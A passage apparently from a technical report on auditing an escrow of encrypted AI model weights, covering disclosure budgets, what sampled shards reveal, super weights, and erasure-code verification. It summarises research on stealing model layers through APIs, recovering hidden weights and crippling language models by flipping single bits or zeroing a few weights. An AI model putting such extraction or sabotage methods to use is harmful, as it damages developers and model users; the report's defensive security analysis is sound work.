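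| One auditor, monthly for five years | about 27,350 | 1.4% |
| Five auditors with separate samples, once | about 2,290 | 0.11% |
| Five auditors with separate samples, monthly for five years | about 133,100 | 6.7% |

The last two rows apply if five beneficiaries each appoint an auditor. The depositor can't stop the auditors from pooling what they saw, so it has to count their combined samples as disclosed. It can avoid most of the extra disclosure by insisting that all five examine the same 459 shards, since the public beacon lets each auditor verify the draw.

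Samples from new versions of the model are harder to count. If the developer trains the next version from a new random start, its weights are unrelated to the old ones and the count returns to zero. But developers often continue training an existing model, and many of the weights change only a little. A shard from January's version is then a good approximation of the same shard in July's, so the two samples belong in one total. With three such versions a year, each audited once, the auditor would open about 6,900 shards in five years, or 0.34%.

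If two samples include the same position, whoever holds both also learns how the extra training changed the weights there. Only about one pair of audits in ten would share any positions.

### What a single shard shows

Anyone who handles the ciphertext knows that it takes up 2 TB, but not how many weights it holds, which could be a trillion at two bytes each or two trillion at one byte each. One opened shard is usually enough to tell, because trained weights are far from random bytes. In bfloat16, the first byte of a weight holds its sign and most of its exponent, which sets its approximate magnitude. If the weights in a shard follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 92% of them begin with one of six byte values. In random data, those six values would account for 2.3% of bytes.

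A shard may also reveal the model's width. Its 500,000 numbers cover about 30 rows of a matrix with 16,384 columns. If some columns hold systematically larger weights than others, the pattern repeats every 16,384 numbers, and a search for repetition will find it. A shard that spans the boundary between two tensors shows where one ends, but such shards are rare. In a deposit with 2,000 tensors, at most about 37% of audits would open one. If the parties sample critical tensors separately, the depositor discloses part of the manifest for this purpose, and that part will probably reveal more about the architecture than the shards do.

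Developers try to keep such facts secret, but they don't always succeed. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) note in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld even the model's size. Using only the public interface and less than $20 of queries, they recovered the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The recovery was exact up to certain transformations that leave the model's outputs unchanged, and it confirmed that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the width, for under $200. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently showed that outsiders could learn a model's width this way. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

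The complete final layer revealed the model's architecture but not its capability. In the reference deposit, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that layer would have 1.6 billion weights, about seven times as many as one audit opens and 0.16% of the total.

One shard is also enough to estimate the standard deviation of a whole matrix to within about 0.1%, if the matrix's rows are broadly alike. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses standard deviations to tell whether one model was made from another. It computes them for each layer's attention matrices, which govern how the model relates words to each other, and compares the layer-to-layer pattern in the two models.

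That method needs data from every layer, and one audit wouldn't provide it. If the reference deposit consisted entirely of 537 MB matrices, it would have about 3,700 of them, and a single sample would include parts of about 430. Five years of monthly samples would include parts of all but two or three. By then the auditors would have seen only 1.4% of the weights, but they could describe almost every matrix in the model.

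### Signs of descent

A depositor may have reasons to hide where its model came from. It may have told investors that it trained the model alone, or it may have built on an open model and ignored its licence.

Descent is now fairly easy to prove with complete weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates how likely two models would be to look this similar if they had started from independent random weights. The tests identified every related pair among the 210 pairs of 21 open models, including models with a lot of further training. They could also show which parts of Llama 3.2-3B came from Llama 3.1-8B.

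*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces models back to their random starting point. In its experiment, two models with different random starting points, both trained on web text, were trained further on children's stories and on program code. The fingerprint of the original starting point survived the change in training data, so it reflects a model's ancestry and not just the data it was trained on.

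These tests used whole models, but an auditor with a single shard can still compare it directly with a public model. Two unrelated lists of 500,000 random numbers usually have a correlation within a few thousandths of zero. A correlation of 0.05 would therefore stand out, even if the auditor compared the shard with every position in a very large model. The depositor could defeat this simple comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't affect its outputs.

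Without a direct match, a shard provides much weaker evidence. *FNF* (2026) reports that models from different families develop distinct weight distributions, which suggests that a shard might hint at the model's family. But the paper's test can't be used on a shard, because it compares the internal activity of two models run on the same inputs, and a shard can't be run.

A smaller sample does little to hide that a model descends from someone else's, because one opening can be enough to reveal it. A depositor with such a model should assume that the first audit will reveal its origin, and should tell the beneficiaries beforehand.

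### Scattered pieces and complete layers

The weights are useful only in combination, and random draws rarely produce useful combinations. Only about one audit in ten would include two neighbouring shards. After five years of monthly audits, the auditor would have about seven of the 537 shards in each large matrix. Very small tensors are an exception, because a shard that overlaps one will probably contain all of it.

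The experiment closest to using a scattered sample of weights comes from image recognition. In *Initializing Models with Larger Ones*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) started small models from weights picked out of larger, trained ones. In one test, a 5-million-weight model took its starting values from one with 22 million, then trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories.

| Starting weights | Accuracy after training |
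|---|---|
| Standard random start | 72.3% |
| Picked at random, with different positions in each matrix | 77.4% |
| Picked at random, with the same positions in every matrix | 81.7% |

Picking the same positions everywhere preserves complete neurons, so the borrowed weights still fit together. When the weights didn't fit together, about half of the benefit disappeared. Mismatched weights still helped, perhaps partly because they had roughly the right size and spread for each layer, which a scattered sample would also reveal. The gain was much smaller when training data was plentiful. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images, even well-matched weights raised accuracy only from 73.9% to 75.6%.

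Xu and colleagues took nearly a quarter of the larger model's weights for the small one, about a thousand times the share that one audit opens. They could also choose which weights to take, while an auditor gets whatever the beacon selects.

Complete layers are more useful to an attacker. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attack that reads a model's weights from the power consumption of the chip running it. It recovered the early layers well but often failed on the deeper ones. For three image classifiers with 0.55 million to 11 million weights, they kept the recovered layers, reset the others, and retrained this partial copy. The more layers they had, the fewer labelled pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, and the more often inputs designed to fool the copy also fooled the original.

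Qaiss and colleagues doubt that their attack would work on large language models, which have many more layers. This should give a depositor little reassurance, because an auditor gets exact weights without any attack. The experiment differs from an audit in that the copier had an unbroken run of layers starting at the input, and the model was at least 90,000 times smaller than the reference deposit.

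### Copying with a public model's help

Other evidence comes from phones and personal computers. Some processors have a protected area that the device's owner can't read, but it is slow, so designers put only part of a model there and run the rest on an ordinary graphics chip, where the owner can read the weights. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five designs of this kind on image classifiers adapted from public models. They assumed that a copier had the exposed weights, the public model, and the protected model's answers to a small number of queries.

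For a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-100, a copy made without the exposed weights was right 15% of the time. Copies made with them were right 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the design, and a copy made with nothing hidden was right 82% of the time. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and dataset, copies made with the exposed weights were 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as copies made without them, and the ratio with nothing hidden was also 4.28. A longer version of the study, *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found similar ratios of 3.85 to 4.56, against 4.57 with nothing hidden.

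These copiers had most of the model. In one design they lacked only the 1% of weights with the largest values. But Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the computation the designers would have to hide to remove the copier's advantage. The average was 82% to 95%, depending on which parts they hid first. In 35 of 48 cases they would have to hide all of it, because exposing even the smallest portion tested, such as a tenth of the layers, still helped the copier. A tenth is not so far from the 6.7% that five auditors could collect between them over five years, although the auditors' shards would be scattered and the models in the study were tiny.

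Disguising the exposed weights has not solved the problem for language models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, made close copies of models despite several published disguises. Their targets included two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, again adapted from public models. They also proposed a stronger disguise that stopped the copying on average, but tested it only against their own attack.

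All three studies depend on the public model, whose weights are so close to the deposited ones that a copier can use them to fill the gaps. A copier can't do this if the depositor trained its model from scratch and never published a version of it. Depositors that adapted an open model are more exposed, but they also have less to lose, since competitors can already download most of what they deposited.

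Li and colleagues suggest designing for this from the start, by keeping a public model unchanged and training small secret additions to it. If a depositor stores these additions as separate tensors, it should count their opened shards separately from those of the public part, because opening the additions does it great harm and opening the public part does none.

### Language models with parts missing

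*Taylor Unswift* (2024), which presents a method for releasing a language model with some weights disguised, reports a test that is more reassuring for depositors. In the test, the MLP weights of Llama-3-8B (those in the layers that process each word separately) were reset and then retrained on the original model's outputs. Those weights make up about 70% of the total, going by the model's published dimensions. The copy was useless even though it kept the other 30% of the weights, in complete matrices. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 256.62, against 12.72 for the original. A copier with a bigger training budget would presumably do better.

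The test doesn't cover weights released in disguised form. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack on released MLP weights that recovered most of the true values for at most $0.22 of computing. Unopened shards in an escrow are properly encrypted, so the failed attempt to relearn missing weights is a better comparison for them than this attack.

It also matters which layers are missing. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2024) argues that deep language models have a transition layer, and that hiding layers before it makes copying much less successful than hiding layers near the output. It reports that hiding only the last layer failed because the copiers could train a replica that worked as well as the original. This agrees with Qaiss and colleagues' finding about the value of early layers. If the parties let the depositor exempt a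 few shards from the draw, exempting early layers probably protects the most.

The value inside a single matrix is also uneven. A matrix is a sum of simple patterns, a few of which often account for most of its effect. *SLIP* (2024) withholds the strongest patterns in each matrix and reports that the remainder is useless and that further training doesn't restore it. A shard shows about 30 complete rows, each of which mixes all the patterns, so the shard may reveal something about the strongest ones, but not how the other 16,000 rows combine them.

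At the opposite extreme, a depositor that has already revealed 95% of its weights gains little by guarding the last 5%, because someone with nearly all of a model effectively has the whole. *All is Not Lost* (2025) describes a way to replace layers lost when computers fail during training. Neighbouring layers partly overlap in function, so the method replaces each lost layer with a weighted average of its neighbours and continues training. The experiments used a model with 500 million weights.

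Nobody seems to have measured what a copier could do with a scattered 0.023%, or even 1%, of a trillion-weight model. The evidence suggests that such a sample would be nearly useless for copying the model and would mainly reveal its size, design and ancestry. But most of the experiments used models thousands of times smaller, so the depositor has to decide how much safety margin it wants.

### What it takes to reveal less

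The depositor can reveal less plaintext by cutting smaller shards. At 100 kB each, the same 459 openings would reveal only 46 MB. The depositor has to choose the shard size before publishing the root, and the deposit would need 20 million wrapped keys and salts, which take up about 4 GB. Even so, a shard of 50,000 weights still reveals facts about the model, such as its number format and the standard deviation of a matrix to within about 0.3%.

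If the auditor insists on reading shards, the parties can restrict this to a guarded room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in a phone or take out a disk. This protects the bulk of the weights very well, because even a person who could memorise one weight per second for eight hours would leave with 28,800 of them, about 6% of a single shard. However, the same person could easily remember that the model is 16,384 numbers wide.

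The room also needs a computer that both sides trust. One supplied by the depositor could falsely report a match, and one supplied by the auditor could contain a hidden transmitter. The parties could buy several machines together, pick one at random to use, and destroy it afterwards.

Destroying the plaintext is easy but hard to verify. In a similar but smaller case, Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before extracting the last layers of its models, and afterwards deleted all the data associated with the attack. OpenAI had to take their word for it. Physically destroying the drives in front of the depositor's staff is better evidence, provided the auditor could not have copied the data first.

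The audit's records can undo these protections. The parties keep the custodians' partial decryptions so that an arbitrator can repeat the checks. Anyone with enough valid partial decryptions for a shard can work out its key, and every custodian already has the ciphertext. If the records are open, all nine custodians can read the sampled shards, whatever happened to the drives in the guarded room. Custodians should encrypt their partial decryptions so that only the sealed machine can read them, and leave a second copy that only the arbitrator can open. The parties should also keep any shard that fails until they settle who was at fault. They can safely destroy shards that pass, because a quorum can always decrypt them again.

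Reopening old shards reveals no new plaintext, but like the trial of new decryption software, it tests only the equipment. It is slightly more useful after the depositor re-encrypts the same weights under new keys. If a faulty program spoiled a large part of the new ciphertext, reopening the old 459 positions would probably reveal it, but a dishonest depositor would make sure to encrypt those positions correctly.

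### A lifetime budget

There appears to be no published method for deciding how much of a secret model an auditor may ever see. The parties could use the following rule.

1. Before the first draw, they set a cap on the share of the deposit that anyone may open during its lifetime, and a separate cap for any single tensor. All auditors count together, and so do all versions of the model that descend from the same training run.
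2. They hold back a fifth of the total for disputes and repeated draws.
3. They list the decryption audits they expect and divide the remainder among them.
4. For each audit, they divide 4.6 by the number of openings. The result is roughly the smallest defect rate that the audit has a 99% chance of catching. If this is too high for the beneficiary, they redistribute the openings or cut smaller shards.

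Suppose the depositor of the reference deposit accepts a cap of 0.5%, or 10,000 shards. No study shows that this is safe, but it is a twentieth of the smallest fraction of layers that helped copiers of small image classifiers. Holding back 2,000 shards leaves 8,000 for audits. The depositor expects to release two related versions a year for five years, so there would be ten audits of 800 shards each. Each audit would have a 99% chance of finding at least one defective shard if about 0.58% of shards were defective.

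The beneficiary might prefer a stricter first audit that can catch a defect rate of 0.1%. This takes 4,598 openings and leaves 378 for each of the other nine audits, which could then catch only a defect rate of about 1.2% or higher. A strict first audit is useful for finding honest mistakes, since the depositor has never done this before. But a depositor that intends to cheat could wait for the weaker audits, so an even split is better against fraud.

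The cap for single tensors matters if the auditor samples a critical tensor separately. In the earlier example, the auditor opened 42 of the tensor's 200 shards. Drawing a fresh 42 shards in each of the ten audits would open about 91% of the tensor's positions, but only 0.02% of the deposit. With a cap of 25%, or 50 shards, the auditor can make only one full draw. In later versions, it would have to reopen the same 42 positions, which catches accidents but not fraud, or rely on checks that reveal no plaintext.

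A depositor could also use up the budget deliberately by re-encrypting the weights repeatedly until no openings remain for the version it wants to spoil. The agreement should count only the audits on the original list against the budget. For any extra change, the depositor must either allow extra openings or leave the last audited deposit in place.

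## Small defects a sample misses, and redundancy as the remedy

A sample of 459 shards is good at finding widespread damage, but it would almost always miss a single defective shard. Such a small defect can matter, because some models stop working after losing one or two weights. The remedy is to store the weights with enough redundancy that the beneficiary can rebuild a small missing part. The figures for the reference deposit are again calculated rather than measured.

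### Weights a model cannot lose

Some language models depend heavily on a few individual numbers, known as super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports how perplexity changed when such weights were set to zero. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, zeroing two super weights raised the perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024.

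The table gives results for the five models whose super weights earlier researchers had located. The last column is accuracy on a set of easy science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
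| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed two of the largest weights in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and found no effect. They chose large weights because nobody had published super weights for these models. The original researchers had identified super weights by looking for weights that cause huge spikes in the model's internal signals. The null result therefore shows that a large weight isn't necessarily critical, but these five models may still have critical weights elsewhere.

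At least one of them is fragile in another way. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) found that changing a single bit could push accuracy below chance in each of seven models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B.

Two super weights would fit in one or two shards of the reference deposit. If they are in two shards and both are defective, an audit with 459 openings would catch at least one about once in 2,200 audits. A dishonest depositor could also find its model's super weights easily. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions caused the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried, and the search took minutes on one graphics chip. The auditor can't do this search because it requires running the model.

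Accidents are much less worrying. If ten shards of the reference deposit contain critical weights and a disk error destroys one shard at random, the chance that it hits one of the ten is 1 in 200,000.

### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have published a test of single weights or bits on a trillion-weight model. The closest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models, which are common among very large models. Most of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

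Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights. Removing ten of its 15,677 experts, the ones that produce the extreme internal signals, cut the model's average score on five hard tests of science, mathematics and programming from 75.64 to 1.81. When they removed experts at random instead, it scored 75.53. Su and colleagues explain that later layers rely on these signals to distribute attention among the words of a text and fail to do so properly without them.

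At two bytes per weight, a deposit of DeepSeek-R1 would have about 1.3 million shards of 1 MB. One expert has about 44 million weights, based on the model's published dimensions, so ten experts would fill about 880 shards. Opening 459 shards would have only a 26% chance of including at least one of those 880. The chance of detection would be lower still if the model's performance depends on only a few numbers inside each expert, which the experiment didn't test.

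DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, although the model could no longer solve any of the competition mathematics problems. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose hugely, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only modestly. To find out whether a damaged model is still useful, beneficiaries should therefore test it on the tasks they need it for and not rely on one measure.

Large models can also lose many of their weights without much harm. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) ranked the experts in Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion weights, by how much each contributed. They removed the lower-ranked half, and the model's accuracy at writing code fell by no more than 2%. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of choosing which experts to remove, in models of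 up to 122 billion weights. The choice of method mattered most when they removed many experts and tested the model on tasks that involve a long series of actions.

Together, these results suggest that a very large model would survive most small accidental losses, but a depositor that knows the model could probably ruin it by spoiling well under 0.1% of the shards.

### Locating and repairing the damage

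Guo and colleagues designed their changes to be hard to notice, because the altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer. In an escrow, such a change can't remain hidden if it happened after the depositor published the root. The shard will fail its hash check on the day the deposit opens, and its number and the manifest then show which tensor is damaged and which rows. (The hashes don't help if the depositor altered the weight before committing to it.)

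Once the beneficiary has located the damage, it can try to repair it. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) changed single bits in two Llama models and tested two repairs. Replacing the damaged tensor with a clean copy restored the model's full accuracy every time. The other repair, for when there was no clean copy, was to switch off the whole block of layers containing the error.

| Model | Accuracy before | With one changed bit | With the damaged block switched off |
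|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with 3 billion weights | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama with 8 billion weights | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

The repaired model is usable because neighbouring layers overlap, but it is clearly worse than the original. The method might not work if the missing shard contained a super weight, since the later layers would still lack the signal they rely on.

The beneficiary could also fill the missing shard with zeros and train the model a little to make up for the loss. It would need to choose carefully which weights to train. Subramanian and colleagues found that training only the super weights of OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy to chance, whereas training 4,096 random weights in the same layers raised it from 60.65% to 64.18%. Small, coordinated adjustments to whole layers also worked well. However, the model's super weights were intact at the start, so the experiment doesn't show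 whether training can replace a lost one.

Restoring a clean copy is by far the best repair, but the depositor may be the only party that has one. The deposit therefore needs to contain enough information to rebuild a missing shard without the depositor's help.

### Making small damage harmless

Customers who spot-check files held by a storage company can also miss small damage. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, called their solution a proof of retrievability. The customer adds redundancy to the file before uploading it, then checks random samples. The samples will probably miss damage to a small part of the file, but the customer can repair it from the redundancy. If there is too much damage to repair, the samples will almost certainly reveal it.

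In their example, redundancy and a million hidden check values make the customer's 2 GB file about 15% larger. If the company damages 0.5% of the file, the chance that it becomes unrecoverable is below 1 in 200,000. A check of 1,000 hidden values has at least a 71% chance of detecting the damage, and the chance that 12 such checks all miss it is below 1 in a million.

Shacham and Waters (2008), in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, observe that it is easier to check that a company has most of a file than that it has all of it. They argue that having most of a file is not good enough, because losing 10% of a company's accounts would be bad, and losing the short table needed to decompress a file would make the whole file useless. Likewise, losing a language model's few super weights would make the whole model useless.

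The redundancy comes from an erasure code, which can use the same straight-line method as Shamir secret sharing. Suppose the deposit has two shards, the numbers 12 and 45. A line through them rises by 33 at each step, so its next two points are 78 and 111. The depositor stores these as extra shards. If the original shards are defective, the beneficiary can draw the line through 78 and 111 and follow it back to 45 and 12. Any two of the four shards are enough. A deposit with more shards needs a more complicated curve, a polynomial. With 2,000,000 original shards, any 2,000,000 of the total will recover everything. Practical codes use remainders or similar arithmetic to keep the extra shards from being longer than the originals.

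If the depositor adds 10% (200,000 extra shards), the deposit has 2,200,000 shards, and the weights can still be recovered after the loss of any 200,000. Recovery fails only if more than 9.1% of the shards are defective, and 49 openings will detect that much damage with 99% probability. If the depositor doubles the number of shards, recovery fails only if more than half are defective, and seven openings are enough. The table uses the simple detection formula.

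| Extra shards | Defective share that prevents recovery | Openings for 99% detection | Openings to miss only once in a million | Stored by each custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | more than 0.99% | 463 | 1,389 | 2.02 TB |
| 10% | more than 9.1% | 49 | 145 | 2.2 TB |
| 50% | more than 33% | 12 | 35 | 3 TB |
| 100% | more than 50% | 7 | 20 | 4 TB |

Shacham and Waters suggest a similar figure of 22 blocks per check when the code doubles the file's size and the customer accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error.

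With 10% redundancy, the auditor no longer needs to find a lone defective shard, because the beneficiary can rebuild it. The auditor also doesn't need to know which tensors are critical, since all shards are equally replaceable. This removes one reason to sample some tensors separately and to disclose part of the manifest.

The depositor also discloses less, because opening 49 shards reveals 49 MB instead of 459 MB. The depositor can reduce the disclosure further by choosing a code that mixes all the shards. In the straight-line example, the original shards remain in the deposit unchanged. If the depositor stored only later points on the line, such as 78, 111, 144 and 177, the beneficiary could still recover everything, but no stored shard would be an original. In the reference deposit, each stored shard would then depend on all 2,000,000 originals, so the auditor would learn very little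 from a small sample about the model's width or ancestry. However, the beneficiary would have to decode the entire 2 TB before using the model, even if nothing was damaged.

### One code for the whole deposit

A single code over 2,000,000 shards takes a lot of computing, so one option is to divide the shards into small groups and give each group its own extra shards. Juels and Kaliski's example adds 32 extra blocks to each group of 223.

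Small groups protect well against accidents but poorly against a dishonest depositor. Suppose the reference deposit has 20,000 groups of 100 shards, with ten extra shards per group, which keeps redundancy at 10%. If damage is random, few groups will lose more than ten shards unless a large part of the deposit is bad. But a depositor can spoil 11 of the 110 shards in one group, and the beneficiary then cannot fully rebuild that group. Only 0.0005% of the deposit is defective, so 49 openings would detect the damage in about one audit in 4,100.

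*Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) describes the same attack by a storage company. Its defence is to shuffle and encrypt the blocks so that the company can't tell which ones belong to the same group. In one simulation, each group had 128 blocks and 12 extra blocks, and the customer checked 1,137 blocks of a 140,000-block file. The company's chance of ruining the file unnoticed was below 1 in 100,000, however many blocks it deleted.

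This defence fails in an escrow because the depositor does the shuffling and knows every group. Having the depositor publish a root for the original shards before a random beacon assigns the groups doesn't solve the problem either. The depositor could spoil one original shard beforehand, wait to see which group it lands in, and then spoil that group's ten extra shards.

The code should therefore cover the whole deposit. In 2008, Curtmola et al. and Shacham and Waters both warned that the usual codes are slow on large files. Faster algorithms now exist, and the program doesn't need to hold all 2 TB in memory, because the code treats each position within the shards separately. The program can read the first 64 bytes of every shard (128 MB in total), encode them, and move on to the next 64. By a rough estimate, a large server could encode the reference deposit within a day.

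### Coding before encryption

The depositor must apply the code to the plaintext and encrypt the resulting shards afterwards. Juels and Kaliski also encode before they encrypt.

If the depositor encrypted first and coded the ciphertext, the redundancy would protect only against lost or damaged ciphertext. If a faulty program encrypted shard 3 as noise, the extra shards would only let the beneficiary rebuild that noise. Nine custodians with full copies already protect well against lost ciphertext, so this redundancy would add little.

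When the code covers the plaintext, the extra shards hold combinations of the weights themselves. Each gets its own key, salt and leaf in the tree, like any other shard, and the auditor samples from all the shards. If shard 3 decrypts to noise, the beneficiary discards it and calculates its correct weights from the others.

The hashes make the redundancy more efficient. An error-correcting code can replace about twice as many missing blocks as it can correct wrong blocks in unknown positions. With 32 extra blocks, for example, it can replace 32 missing blocks but correct only 16 hidden errors. Curtmola and colleagues point out that a system that can recognise every bad block can treat those blocks as missing. In an escrow, a failed hash check identifies a bad block.

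The depositor should apply the code to the salts of the original shards as well as their weights. Otherwise, a beneficiary that rebuilt shard 3 would have the right weights but couldn't check them against the plaintext commitment, because the salt would have been lost with the shard.

### When the encoder is the suspect

In cloud storage, the customer encodes its own file to guard against the company that stores it, so it has no reason to encode the file wrongly. In an escrow, the depositor encodes the weights and is also the party that might cheat.

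A dishonest depositor could fill the 200,000 extra shards with random numbers and commit to them correctly. Every hash check would pass, but the deposit would have no redundancy. The depositor could then spoil one shard containing a super weight, and 49 openings would almost certainly miss it. The auditor can't detect the false extras by examining them one at a time, because the correct value of each depends on all 2,000,000 original shards.

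Blockchains have the same problem. The producer of a block of transactions may withhold part of its data, and small computers on the network need to check that all the data is available without downloading the whole block. In data availability sampling, the producer adds redundancy to the block and the small computers request random pieces. Because the producer who might withhold data also does the encoding, designers need a way to check the encoding. Celestia's design uses fraud proofs, and Ethereum's uses polynomial commitments. Proximity tests, from research on cryptographic proofs, are a third option.

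#### Fraud proofs

With fraud proofs, everyone assumes the encoding is correct until somebody proves otherwise. The producer arranges the data in a square and extends every row and column with its own code. Anyone who has the full data and finds a wrongly encoded row can publish enough of that row to prove the error.

For the reference deposit, the square would have 1,415 shards on each side. Doubling both sides gives about eight million shards, or 8 TB. A fraud proof would contain at least 1,416 shards from one row, or about 1.4 GB, compared with about 2 TB for a single code over the whole deposit. The rows and columns are small groups, but shards recovered in a row can help recover columns, and vice versa, so a depositor has to spoil about a quarter of the square to prevent recovery.

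On a blockchain, many computers have the complete, readable data, but in an escrow only the depositor does, so nobody else could discover the fraud until the deposit opened. A fraud proof would still help the beneficiary claim a penalty, but the beneficiary wouldn't get a working model from it.

#### Polynomial commitments

A polynomial commitment fixes a curve with one short value. The commitment scheme limits how complicated the curve can be, so every point on it belongs to a correct encoding. The depositor supplies each shard with a short proof that it lies on the committed curve, and the auditor checks the proof when opening the shard. A false extra shard fails this check, so the beneficiary can discard it, and 49 openings are enough with 10% redundancy.

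This takes much more computing than hashing. The usual scheme handles about 31 bytes at a time, so the depositor would need roughly 65 billion elliptic-curve operations to commit to 2 TB. If one processor core does 100,000 a second, that is about 180 core-hours, or less than two hours on 100 cores. Proofs for all 2,200,000 shards would take more computing and about 100 MB of storage.

The usual scheme also depends on public values that somebody has to generate from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. If the parties generate the values jointly, the scheme is safe as long as at least one of them destroys its part of the secret. A large quantum computer could still break the scheme. The depositor would also need to add random values to the commitments, for the same reason it salts its hashes.

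#### Proximity tests

A proximity test checks that nearly all the shards agree with one correct encoding. It uses the hash tree the depositor has already built and needs no secret setup.

Suppose each shard holds two numbers. The first numbers of the two original shards are 12 and 45, and the second numbers are 7 and 30. The depositor creates extra shards by extending the first numbers along one straight line and the second numbers along another. After the root is public, a beacon supplies two random multipliers, say 3 and 2. For every shard, the depositor then publishes three times the first number plus twice the second.

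| Shard | First number | Second number | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 | 195 |
| 3 (extra) | 78 | 53 | 340 |
| 4 (extra) | 111 | 76 | 485 |

The combined numbers also lie on a line, rising by 145 at each step. If the depositor had put 60 and 20 in shard 3 instead, the true combination would be 220, which isn't on the line. If the depositor publishes 220, everyone can see that the encoding is wrong. If it publishes 340, the auditor will catch the false value by opening shard 3 and computing the combination.

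The multipliers must be chosen after the root is fixed. A depositor that knew them in advance could put 80 and 50 in shard 3, which also gives 340. The sample must be drawn after the depositor publishes the combined numbers, because a depositor that knew the sample could falsify the numbers outside it. The audit therefore needs two beacon values, the first for the multipliers and a later one for the sample.

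For the reference deposit, the depositor would read all the weights once more and publish about 32 MB of combined numbers. These would reveal some information about the weights unless the depositor mixed in a correctly encoded list of random numbers that it had committed to at the start.

The test allows for a few wrong shards, which are harder to correct than ordinary defective ones. They match their hashes, so the beneficiary can't tell which to discard, and the code can correct only half as many. With 10% redundancy, the code can correct about 4.5% of the shards instead of 9.1%, so the auditor needs 99 openings instead of 49. If the depositor doubles the number of shards, the auditor needs 17 openings instead of seven.

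| | Fraud proofs | Polynomial commitments | Proximity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy in this example | Both sides of a square doubled | 10% | 10% |
| Stored by each custodian | 8 TB | 2.2 TB | 2.2 TB |
| Extra work after encoding | Almost none, unless there is a dispute | About 180 core-hours, plus proofs | One more pass over the weights |
| Openings for 99% detection | About 16, if the encoding is correct | 49 | 99 |
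| Main drawback | Nobody can find the fraud before the deposit opens | Secret setup, and vulnerable to quantum computers | Twice as many openings |

A proximity test with 10% redundancy looks like the best choice for an escrow. It reveals 99 MB of plaintext, about a fifth of what the audit of 459 shards reveals, and protects the beneficiary even if the depositor spoils a few carefully chosen shards. A lifetime budget of 8,000 openings would allow 80 such audits. All the parts exist, but nobody seems to have combined them for encrypted model weights. The depositor's engineers would have to write and test the encoding software before the first deposit.

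## Checking the whole deposit and confirming which model it holds

A deposit of random numbers, correctly committed and encrypted, would pass even if the auditor opened every shard. Redundancy doesn't help, because an erasure code works as well on random numbers as on weights. All of these checks compare one part of the deposit with another, so finding out whether it holds a model, and which one, requires comparing it with something outside the escrow. The figures for the reference deposit are again calculated, not measured.

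### Tying the root to a known model

Anyone who reads an opened shard can easily tell random bytes from trained weights. A more careful depositor could draw fake weights from a bell curve with the same spread as its real matrices. It could also deposit a genuine model other than the promised one, such as last year's version or a public model with small changes. That model would load and answer questions, and the beneficiary might not notice the substitution until it had lost access to the promised model.

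The beneficiary usually expects a particular model, either the one that a government institute tested or the one its citizens already use through the developer's service. The plaintext commitments can tie the deposit to that model. They don't depend on the encryption, so the depositor can build a separate Merkle tree over them alone, whose top hash (the plaintext root) identifies the weights. When the institute tests the model, the testing computer hashes the loaded weights with the salts. The institute then signs the plaintext root along with the test scores. Custodians hold the list of plaintext commitments, so they can recompute the plaintext root and confirm that the same commitments sit under the escrow's main root.

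The signature is reliable only to the extent that the institute controls the testing computer. If the institute sends its questions to a service that the developer runs, the developer could hash one set of weights and use a different set to answer the questions.

Developers often train a model with two bytes per weight and serve a compressed copy with one byte or less. The compressed copy has a different plaintext root, although most people would call it the same model, so the parties should decide which version to deposit. If they choose the two-byte version, the deposit should include the conversion program, so that somebody can convert the weights and compare the result with the served copy.

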